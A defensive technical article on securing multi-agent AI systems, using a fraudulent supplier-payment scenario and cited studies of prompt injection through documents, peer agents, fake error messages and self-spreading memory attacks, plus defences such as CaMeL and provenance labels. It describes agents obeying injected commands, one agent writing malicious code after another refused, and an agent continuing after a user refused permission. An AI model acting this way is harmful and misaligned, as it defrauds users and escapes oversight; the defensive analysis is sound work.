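OWASP's list of risks for agents includes insecure inter-agent communication. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this as unauthenticated or unprotected messages that allow spoofing. The security company Palo Alto Networks adds a lack of "semantic validation", meaning checks on a message's content. Encryption and signatures do not help when a message is genuine but its content is false, so a developer who read only the first summary could miss this risk.

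### How a supplier's page becomes a payment

Suppose a company has a research agent that can browse the web and a payment agent that can send money. An employee asks for 40 air filters. The research agent finds a supplier's page where an attacker has replaced the bank account number, then sends the payment agent a JSON message.

| Field | Value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | 7731 | The company's order system |
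| Supplier | Harlow Filters | The supplier's page |
| Amount | £1,840.00 | The supplier's page |
| Account | Ends in 0926 | The supplier's page, as altered by the attacker |
| Verified | True | The research agent's model |

The payment agent's program first checks the signature, a code that the sender's program computes from the message and a secret key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. The program then compares the message with a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each one accepts. The amount is a positive number and the account number has the right length, so the message passes and the payment agent sends £1,840 to the attacker.

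Both checks worked as designed. The signature check would have caught a message that an outsider forged in the research agent's name, and the schema check would have rejected a sentence in the amount field. But the research agent did send this message, and the attacker's account is real, so the message passed both checks, neither of which tests who owns the account.

The research agent copied the page accurately, so testing how well it reads would not reveal a fault either. The "verified" field is the most misleading part of the message. A model may have filled it in only because the schema required a value, but the payment agent's developer assumes that someone checked the account against a record.

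Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe the general cause in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. When one agent prepares the values and another acts on them, the second lacks the context to check them, so it accepts the first agent's errors as valid. This is one of 193 threats they list. They used generative AI to suggest threats and had an expert review the results, so the list shows what could go wrong but not how often.

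### The same attack through a user, a document and a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would run malware on the computer that hosts the agent. The direct test put the malicious command in the user's message. The retrieval test hid it in a document that the agent fetched to answer an ordinary question. In the peer test, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run terminal commands.

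The paper's rates differ greatly between versions. The first version is from July 2025, and the current abstract gives the figures from the revised version.

| Route | First version, 17 models | Revised version, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% | 94.4% |
| Retrieved document | 52.9% | 83.3% |
| Peer agent | 82.4% | 100% |

These are shares of models, not of attempts. The first version gives one yes-or-no result per model for each route. In the revised version, each model faced six malicious prompts per route and counted as vulnerable if at least one worked. The extra attempts probably explain much of the increase.

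A single model, Llama 4, accounts for the difference between 94.4% and 100%. The results for individual prompts are more informative. The next table lists some of the models with the number of the six prompts that worked on each, and gives the average for all 18 models.

| Model | Direct | Retrieved document | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
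| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Magistral Medium | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All 18 models | About 74% | About 58% | About 81% |

Attacks through a peer agent made the most difference for models that resisted the other two routes, and little or no difference for models that were already easy to attack.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat peers as inherently trustworthy, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The direct and retrieved prompts contained the command plus wording meant to trick the model, such as false urgency. In the peer test, the second agent received only the command, which may have looked less suspicious, and its system prompt said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. A fairer test would send the same bare command once from a user and once from a peer. The result is worrying for developers under either explanation,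 since the first agent may strip out the wording that would have alerted the second.

The agents had minimal system prompts, and the models are all from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on models from 2026, so the 100% figure may not apply to them.

In a further test on three models, the peer attack's success depended on the second agent's tools. The attack failed on all three models when the agent's only tool checked whether a computer was reachable, because the model passed just the computer's address to the tool, but it worked on all three when the tool was a file-search program that can also start other programs. The direct and retrieved attacks succeeded even with the reachability tool, which pasted the model's text into a command line. A tool that accepted only a parsed address would have blocked those attacks too.

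### A false error message

Many multi-agent systems have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns steps to the others and uses their reports to decide what happens next. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked three such open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with near-default settings. None of the agents was malicious, and the attacker controlled only a file or web page that the user asked the system to read.

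In the simplest attack, the file contained a fake error message saying that the system had to run the file to read it. The file-reading agent returned this text, and the orchestrator treated it as a real error and told another agent to run the file. When given malicious web pages, the systems ran the attacker's code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time with some combinations of model and orchestrator.

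Earlier kinds of indirect prompt injection almost never achieved this on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to metadata, meaning the status reports, error messages and other information that agents use to coordinate. An orchestrator has to react to error messages to recover from real errors. The attack exploits this by making text from an untrusted source look like another agent's status report, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

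One agent's refusal did not always protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment warning that the code was dangerous and should not be run, and a third agent ran it.

A developer can prevent this forgery by having ordinary code report the status. The program that opens a file can detect whether the operation failed and return one of a few fixed status codes, such as "not found" or "no permission". It puts the file's text in a separate field, and the orchestrator uses only the status code to choose how to recover from an error. The text can still mislead a model that reads it, but the orchestrator will no longer treat it as an error report.

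### From one assistant to the next

An attack can also copy itself from agent to agent. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces this to the 2024 study *Prompt Infection*, in which a compromised agent passed a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it. More recent work shows that attacks can also spread between agents that aren't directly connected.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had private memories and could not message one another. Their users exchanged ordinary documents, such as reports and handover notes. An assistant that read a poisoned report could store the attacker's instructions in its memory and later write them into a new document, which a colleague's assistant would read. The study used 36 simulated workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 assistants, and each attack started from one poisoned document.

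In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60–80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hand-offs. These results depended on the attacker's server, which received each new document from an infected assistant and inserted a fresh copy of the attack. Without the server, the attack degraded with each hand-off because the assistants shortened or paraphrased the instructions.

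A company could therefore prevent the stronger version of the attack by blocking connections to unknown servers. The researchers argue that many assistants lack this restriction, citing OpenClaw, which can fetch pages from any public site by default. The figures also reflect a well-prepared attacker, since the researchers tuned the attack separately for each model until it survived two hand-offs in practice runs.

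How far an attack spreads depends on how much people share and how vulnerable each assistant is. An outbreak keeps growing only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. In the quietest simulations, an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from others, so at least 1/1.2, or about 83%, of hand-offs would have to transmit the attack. In the busiest, with 4.6 documents each, about 22% would be enough. The real thresholds are probably higher, because several documents may go to the same person and some arrive before the sender's assistant is infected. A check that stops half of all transmissions might therefore end an outbreak in a quiet office but not in a busy one.

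Tests should follow an attack through several hand-offs between agents, since the first hand-off cannot show whether the attack will die out. *Mind Viruses* (2026) estimates an infection rate for each generation of agents. After two agents interact, a language model checks the second agent's files. It counts the agent as infected only if the files contain both the attacker's idea and instructions likely to make the agent spread it. In one example, the rate at the third hand-off was about 16%.

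*AgentWorm* (2026) describes a framework that loads certain workspace files into the system prompt at the start of every session. If an agent saves a peer's instructions in one of these files, the model later receives them in the same place as its developer's instructions. The agent also cannot distinguish its owner's instructions from those of anyone else in a shared channel. Developers should make the files loaded into the system prompt read-only for the agent and keep its notes elsewhere.

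Few studies so far have examined slow attacks of this kind. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how quickly the attack takes effect. Only nine of the 144 classifications were for attacks that target groups of agents, their suppliers or their governance and that either work across sessions or originate in the model.

### Three agents and one source

A company might try to prevent the fraudulent payment by adding a checking agent. When the payment agent asks it to confirm the account number, the checking agent opens the supplier's page and finds the same number. This isn't independent confirmation, because the original number came from that page too.

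Suppose 1% of supplier pages show a fraudulent account number. An agent that reads the same page will confirm the number whether or not it is genuine, so the chance of fraud is still 1% after the confirmation. Ten more agents reading that page would not change this. Suppose instead that the program compares the number with the company's own payment records, which match 99% of genuine numbers and, because of occasional errors, 1% of fraudulent ones. A match then reduces the chance of fraud to about 0.01%.

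In general, a confirmation is useful only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The odds of fraud after a confirmation are

odds before × P(confirmation if fraudulent) / P(confirmation if genuine).

For a second look at the same page, the fraction is 1. For the payment records, it is 1/99.

Agents can also confirm each other's claims in a circle. For example, a research agent might write that Harlow Filters is an approved supplier. A checking agent stores this in a shared database, and the research agent later finds the entry and cites it as confirmation. No new information has entered the system, but someone reading the log would see two agents agreeing and a record that looks independent.

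Confidence scores can make this worse. If the research agent reports the account number with a confidence of 0.97, the score may reflect only how clearly the page displayed the number. A neatly forged page could well score higher than a blurred scan of a real invoice. A developer who lets the payment agent skip a check when the score is above 0.95 is treating the model's confidence that it read the number correctly as evidence of who owns the account.

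When agents confirm each other's claims, the program should count original sources instead of agents. Each message carries a list of the original sources behind it, and the program treats messages with the same list as one piece of evidence. This exposes circular confirmation, where two agents seem to support each other but both claims come from the same web page. It won't detect two pages that an attacker wrote separately, so at least one source for a payment should be a record that outsiders cannot edit.

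### Authenticated senders and narrow messages

Signatures are still necessary because an attacker who can reach the payment agent could otherwise send it a payment request directly, without first misleading the research agent. The signature should cover the intended recipient and a unique message number as well as the content, so that nobody can redirect an old message or send it twice.

The program also has to check whether the sender is allowed to make that kind of request. For example, a research agent might be allowed to propose a supplier but not to approve a payment. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look harmful. One agent gave a non-owner a file listing the senders and subject lines of 124 e-mails. These requests came from people, but an agent without a rule about who may ask for what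 would be just as exposed to requests from other agents.

A known sender can still conceal the purpose of a request. In an experiment from *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), an adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent when the professor was free on one day of the week. Combining the answers revealed the professor's weekly calendar. The professor's agent disclosed the free times and named the calendar events in 100% of runs. Authentication would not have prevented this, because nothing was wrong with any single request or its sender.

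Narrow message types limit what a misled agent can pass on. If the professor's agent could answer only "free" or "busy" for one proposed time, it could not have named the events. The adversary could still have worked out when the professor was busy by sending enough requests, so the program would also need to limit the total number of requests across all senders.

The payment agent could accept a message that contains only an order number and a supplier number. Its program would look up the bank account in the company's records, so a web page could no longer supply one. The research agent could use a second message type to propose a new supplier for an employee to review. It may also need to send free text, such as a comparison of two filters, but that text can go to the employee instead of the payment agent.

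This design moves the risk to the supplier records. If any agent can edit them after reading a web page, the attacker can use that page to get their account number into the records.

### A label no higher than the least trusted source

Some messages have to include facts from outside, such as a new supplier's price. The program can attach a provenance label to them, which records their sources outside the model, like the source field of a memory entry. The rule for memory summaries then applies to everything an agent writes:

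trust in an output = the lowest trust among everything the model read to produce it.

A model's output gets the lowest trust label of everything in its prompt, including text that seems irrelevant. If the research agent's model reads the employee's request and the supplier's page in one prompt, the page could influence any value the model writes, even the order number, so all the output gets the page's label. The program can keep the order number's higher label by copying the number directly from the order system instead of having the model rewrite it.

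| Field | How the program obtained it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Copied from the order system | Company record |
| Supplier and amount | Written by the model after it read the page | Outside page |
| Account, as first sent | Written by the model after it read the page | Outside page |
| Account, after a lookup | Copied from the supplier records | Company record |

The last row shows how a value can properly get a higher label. The program replaces the number from the page with one from a better source, instead of raising the label on the original, and alerts someone if the two differ. Neither an agent's statement that it has verified a value nor another agent's summary should ever raise the label.

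When agents pass source labels along with text, the message's signature should cover both. A label from another company is only that company's claim about its sources, so the receiving program should treat the message like any other outside text unless there is a good reason to rely on the claim.

Labels in the prompt are weaker than labels outside the model, for the same reason that delimiters are. Lupinacci and colleagues consider tagging, an earlier proposal for marking messages from other agents, insufficient on its own. A label outside the model lets ordinary code refuse an action under rules the developer sets for each label.

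The main practical problem is that low labels spread. Once an agent has read a web page, everything it writes afterwards in that context gets the page's label, and so does everything written by agents that read its output. After a few hand-offs, nearly all the text may have the lowest label, and the labels are then of little use to the program. Developers can slow this by giving each task a fresh context and by using one model call to read the page and another, which never sees the page, to handle the company's data.

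### Trust scores learned from messages or behaviour

Some systems estimate how trustworthy a message is instead of tracking its source. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes A-Trust, which uses a language model's attention weights, the internal numbers that determine how much each piece of text influences the next step. A-Trust has six small classifiers, each trained to recognise one fault: factual error, inconsistency, irrelevance, bias, unclear expression or poor writing. The system filters out messages that score above a threshold and records each agent's violations. In the paper's tests, the scores separated faulty messages from sound ones better than GPT-4o's ratings did.

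None of the six faults concerns where a message came from or whether its sender is authorized to make the request. The fraudulent payment message is relevant, consistent, unbiased and clearly written. Its account number is wrong, but nothing in the text shows this, so a better classifier of the same kind would not help. The scores are more useful against agents that produce careless or incoherent work.

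The choice of threshold can cause another problem. The paper's example method picks the threshold that maximises the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. This does not account for how common attacks are, so a developer who expects few attacks would need to give false positives more weight.

A score based on an agent's past behaviour has different weaknesses. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust by how often an agent paid the cost of checking a partner's work. Agents checked less when the partner had a good record, and far more when they had no memory of that record. Two failures close together made them much more suspicious than two spread out over time, even though the last failure was more recent in the spread-out case.

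An attacker could exploit this by spacing out the fraud. The research agent might also have an excellent record only because, until today, none of the pages it read were fraudulent. A good record, like a website's helpfulness, should not remove the check on a bank account, though a poor record can justify extra checks.

### Delegation when no agent is trusted blindly

One objection is that delegation becomes pointless if agents distrust every message from other agents. If the payment agent had to repeat all the research agent's work, the company might as well use one agent. Repeating the work also would not help much, since the payment agent would read the same page.

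The label rule lowers trust in a message because of what the sender has read, not because the sender is another agent. An agent that reads only the company's order system can pass on its results with that system's label, and other agents can rely on them as much as on the system itself. The research agent's output is still useful for finding suppliers, comparing prices and preparing the order. The payment agent needs independent evidence only for the few values that could send money to the wrong place.

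The time employees spend on checks depends on how often that evidence is already on file. Suppose the research agent prepares 100 orders a month and saves an employee 20 minutes on each, or about 33 hours. If 92 orders go to known suppliers, the program can look up their accounts automatically. For the other eight, an employee spends ten minutes phoning each supplier on a number from an independent source, which takes 80 minutes a month.

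If all 100 orders went to new suppliers, the calls would take nearly 17 hours, about half the time the agent saves. That company might skip the calls for small orders and accept some fraud, or buy from fewer suppliers.

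## Limiting what an accepted input can cause

Most of the designs that failed in earlier sections let an input influence anything the agent does once the input has passed the check. One missed attack on the e-mail assistant can therefore reach the whole mailbox and the tool for sending mail. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns of a similar mistake with credentials. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't establish which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

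The alternative, in line with David C's advice, is to assume that some attacks will get through and to use ordinary code to prevent unacceptable effects. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They apply this to the agent's answers too, since an answer can leak data through a link or contain text that misleads another agent.

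### The privileges of whoever wrote the text

David C recommends the rule that when a model processes text from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". The rule comes from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection".

A model should have only the privileges shared by everyone whose text is in its prompt. For example, a stranger can send a message to the user of an e-mail assistant, but cannot search her mailbox or send mail from her account. A model that reads the stranger's message should therefore be able to write her a summary, but not call the search or send tools. An attacker who took complete control of that model could do little more than show her text, which they could already do by e-mailing her.

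The program has to remove privileges, such as a send tool, no later than the agent's first untrusted read, and must not restore them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares agents that give up their send tool at different points. If an agent reads a stranger's e-mail, then a secret, and only then gives up the tool, the e-mail can make the agent send the secret before it loses the tool. Giving up the tool between the e-mail and the secret is still too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

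Dongol gave a machine-checked proof that this is enough for any agent with a fixed plan. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single tool call, and that secrets do not affect when the model follows the instruction. It does not cover agents that choose each action as they go, as the e-mail assistant has done so far.

In this proof, an agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the same agent with a model that never obeys injected text. For example, an agent might send the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that triggers this reply gains the attacker nothing, because an honest request would have produced the same reply. An injection that adds a password reset code to the reply does cause a leak. By this definition, a program that blocks every tool call is also secure, so developers need to test separately whether the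 agent can still do its job.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Working out the privileges of every author takes time. Two simpler rules consider only which capabilities an agent combines.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside in one agent. An attacker can then use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to send out the private data. An e-mail assistant has all three capabilities. In Willison's example, a stranger's e-mail asks an assistant to forward the user's password reset messages and then delete them.

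Developers can easily overlook a way for an agent to send data out, because messages are not the only one. An agent that loads an image can put stolen data in the image's address, as happened in the EchoLeak attack, and a link that the user clicks can also carry data. According to Willison, companies have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the way data could leave. But a user who connects tools from several suppliers can create the same combination, and no single supplier can then fix it. Even one tool can be enough. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code as well as public issues, which anyone can write, and it could open pull requests that made what it had read public.

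Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state (for example, by deleting a file or buying something) or communicate externally. If it needs all three, it should not act without supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions.

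Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical e-mail assistant in three ways. The last column adds an attack that could still work against each design.

| Properties the agent keeps | Meta's design | Attack that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Private data, and acting or communicating | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A thief writes from a trusted sender's account |
| Untrusted input, and acting or communicating | Has no sensitive data, for example in a test environment | A stranger's e-mail makes it send spam |
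| Untrusted input and private data | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A stranger's e-mail produces a false summary |

Under the third design, the assistant can still write to trusted recipients. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution against treating mail within an organisation as safe. An injected message could be a request for a colleague to approve a risky action or ignore a security alert.

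In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. However, the diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a copy of Meta's article, labels every combination of two properties "Safe". Willison later updated the post to object that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that edits a company's public help pages could replace the support number with a fraudster's.

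The objection applies to the diagram, but the article makes a weaker claim. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says satisfying it is not sufficient. Developers should treat it as a minimum and ask what an attacker could do with the two properties that remain.

An agent can also switch pairs during a session. For example, it might research a topic on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files. The loss has to be permanent because the web pages stay in the agent's context.

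### Six ways to arrange the work

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that let an agent do useful work under such limits. Each makes the agent less general but more resistant to injection.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | The choice of action, if the attacker can write the request |
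| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | The content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a narrow value, such as yes or no | The value for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | The text that the second model returns |
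| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and models without tools | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's message from the context before the model writes its reply | The query made from the message, but not the wording of the reply |

Plan-then-execute suits an e-mail assistant because, for most tasks, the assistant can choose its actions before it reads text from strangers. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an e-mail to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the address, but it can change the body of the e-mail, which comes from the calendar.

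A plan that fixes only the tool names gives much less protection. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file-organising assistant commits to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still use these commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The plan should therefore also fix the destination folder.

Map-reduce limits the damage further when the agent has many documents to read. For example, to collect a month's invoices, the program gives each file to a separate model call, which may answer only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a real one. The malicious file doesn't affect how the agent treats the other files.

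In the dual LLM pattern, the planning model can use a value without reading it. The model that reads outside text might find an address in an e-mail, and ordinary code stores the address under a name such as "VAR1". The planning model returns a call to send a message to VAR1. The code inserts the address only when it runs the call, so an instruction hidden in the address never enters the planning model's prompt.

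### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with a check on every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes these capabilities as records of where a value came from and who may read it.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send her latest bank statement to the address in the letting agent's e-mail. Such a system would handle the request in five steps.

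1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen any e-mails.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the letting agent's e-mail and stores it in a variable. The planning model never receives its text.
3. The program asks a second model to extract the address from the e-mail. This model is "quarantined", meaning that it has no tools and can only return a value.
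4. The interpreter attaches a capability to each value. It records that the address came from an outside e-mail and that only the user and her bank may read the statement. A new value inherits the records of the values that went into it.
5. Before it runs the send call, the interpreter compares these records with a policy. If the policy forbids sending private data to anyone who isn't on its list of readers, the interpreter refuses the call.

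An instruction in the e-mail to delete the inbox fails because the program contains no call that deletes anything. An instruction to return a different address may work on the quarantined model. Since the program does include sending a message, only the policy check can then prevent the statement from going to the attacker.

The same policy also blocks the letting agent's real address, because it too came from outside. The assistant then has to ask the user or give up. Strict checks like this reduce the number of tasks an LLM agent can complete.

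### What CaMeL blocks on AgentDojo, and what it costs

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), earlier tests on the AgentDojo benchmark showed that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting the agent's tools, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. A later test suggests that the drop can be much larger when CaMeL's policy checks are on.

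In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its checks off and on. They also tested their own agent, Randori, whose checks are always on. Each agent attempted 16 harmless tasks three times. The attack column covers only the runs that finished, since some of CaMeL's did not.

| Agent | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
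| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 432 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's checks stopped the few attacks that had succeeded but also nearly halved the number of completed tasks. With only 16 different tasks, the completion rates have margins of error of about 20 to 27 percentage points, so the smaller differences between Randori and CaMeL without checks could easily be due to chance.

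Most of the protection came from planning before reading. In 97 of the benchmark's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. For example, an instruction to transfer money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. The policy checks matter more in the other 47, where the user's task already includes the kind of action the attacker wants.

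Some of the lost tasks may be impossible to recover without weakening security. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, another system that enforces policies on an agent's code. TypeGuard completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies. TypeGuard's developers say many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

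CaMeL has drawbacks even without policies, because its planning model must write the whole program before it sees any results. Developers have to describe the exact format of each tool's output in advance. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks for several cooperating agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may continue to shrink as models improve. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL was much slower than defences based on prompts or filters, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

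### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

CaMeL's records protect data only if the interpreter tracks every way in which one value can affect another. Garby and colleagues found that it misses several. In a simplified version of one, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is below a limit. The interpreter marks "rich" as secret only if it carries out the change. If the balance is above the limit, "rich" stays true and unmarked, and the program can send an e-mail that reveals this.

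The attacker normally can't write CaMeL's program, so this attack depends on the planning model happening to write one with this structure. Another gap is that the interpreter doesn't track the code that restarts a failed program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each restart can reveal a little more of it. Garby and colleagues also found that the interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted after the program inserts it into a longer text.

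The separation between planning and reading can also fail when the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, as in one banking task. With the policy checks off, the planning model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file by calling the matching tool. The file's author could then choose the agent's actions, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

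Agents that each run CaMeL can still be vulnerable as a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the data, which contained an injected instruction. The orchestrator had the data summarised without reading it, then put the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added a step that e-mailed the data to the attacker.

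The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. In an adapted version of AgentDojo with policies off, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. These were the benchmark's fixed attacks, and none of them worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The result is still more informative than a detector's score on fixed attacks, because it is consistent with an argument about which data can reach which model.

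Randori avoids the known gaps in the interpreter by running on one whose rules for tracking data have a machine-checked proof. It also tests and revises its program in a simulated environment before running it on real data, so errors caused by secret data can't influence the revisions. It recovers some of the lost tasks by allowing "endorsement", where the program explicitly accepts a specific untrusted value as trusted. The planning model must decide on any endorsement before it reads anything from outside.

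Endorsement also allowed the only two successful attacks in Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer harmless tasks (with Qwen3.7-plus, 30 of 48 instead of 36). According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind. These systems can track where an account number came from but can't check whether it belongs to the right person.

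### Asking the user

When a rule is too strict for some tasks, developers often let the user approve the exceptions. This works only if the user understands the request and has time to read it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies problems with user review in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, in some cases because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a prompt may show a routine command but not the contents of the setup script it runs. These counts don't measure how often approval prevents harm, since users are unlikely to report an attack that they stopped with one click.

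Users may stop reading partly because people pay less attention to repeated warnings, according to evidence cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). The paper also cites usage data showing that experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code used automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have replaced approval with another form of supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns tool developers not to interpret repeated approvals as trust, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. A program that learns from such approvals could give an agent permissions that the user never meant to grant.

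Refusing a permission request may not prevent the effect the user wanted to avoid. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued in another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The program should therefore block the refused effect, such as changing a certain file, and not just one command.

Some companies now let a model review most actions instead of asking the user. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode the default on several plans in 2026. This reduces the number of approval prompts, but the model can make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.

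The scope of the user's approval also matters. Dongol describes an agent that asks the user to approve a reply but records only that it may use the send tool once. An injected instruction can make the agent send private data first. The program allows this message, then blocks the reply because the approval has been used up. If the approval covers the exact recipient and text, the injected call can pass only if it sends the reply the user approved. An attacker who can time the messages might still learn whether the private data matches the reply, but that is a much smaller leak.

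Users see fewer prompts when they approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that products more often show a single line with the raw command, which non-technical users typically can't judge. It also warns that an "always allow" button reduces fatigue but silently expands what the agent can do.

A developer can limit approval requests to actions that need the user's attention. If the e-mail assistant asks the user to approve 100 actions a day and each takes ten seconds to review, she spends about 17 minutes on approvals. If it asks only when a message would go to a new recipient, it might make three requests a day, which she can read properly. Ordinary code should build each request from the actual tool call, because an attacker may have influenced the model's description of it. The request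 should show the full address and text, and whether the user can undo the action. She may still miss data hidden in invisible characters, so the program should remove these characters before it asks.

### Limits that the model must not set

A sandbox restricts what a program can do. For example, it might let a coding agent write files only in the project's folder and block it from using the network. The agent can then run code without anyone reviewing it first, because the operating system will block anything outside those limits. But the limits have to come from somewhere the model cannot influence.

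Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, had a flaw of this kind. The model can specify the folder in which a command runs, which is reasonable, but according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could also use that folder to set the sandbox's write boundary. If the model named a folder outside the project, the sandbox allowed writing there.

The agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process had permission. An attacker whose text influenced the model could in principle have exploited this, although the record contains no reports of attacks. GitHub scored the flaw at 8.6 out of 10, or "high". The ban on network access still worked, which would have made it harder to send stolen files out, but it would not have prevented the agent from changing a file that the user later ran.

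OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0. The program now takes the folder where the user started the session, converts its path to standard form, and sets the boundary from that. The model can still choose where to run a command, but its choice no longer affects the boundary.

The e-mail assistant would have the same flaw if its payment tool accepted a spending limit from the model, or if its send tool had a field called "approved" that the model could fill in. A developer can look for such flaws by listing every value that a check uses and tracing where each one comes from. If the model wrote the value, or could edit the file that contains it, the check doesn't limit the model.

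### The e-mail assistant, rebuilt

The original assistant put the user's request, strangers' e-mails and all its tools into one loop. The rebuilt version divides the work between two models and ordinary code.

- The planning model reads only what the user types and the descriptions of the tools. It returns a fixed plan, including the recipient of each message.
- The reading model gets one e-mail at a time, without tools or other private data. It returns a summary or a narrow value, such as a date.
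- The program runs the plan and takes addresses from the user's request or her address book. If a message would go to anyone else, it shows her the exact message and asks for approval.
- The program displays summaries as plain text, without images or working links. It keeps deleted mail for 30 days, and it pays only accounts in the user's own records, up to a limit that she has set.

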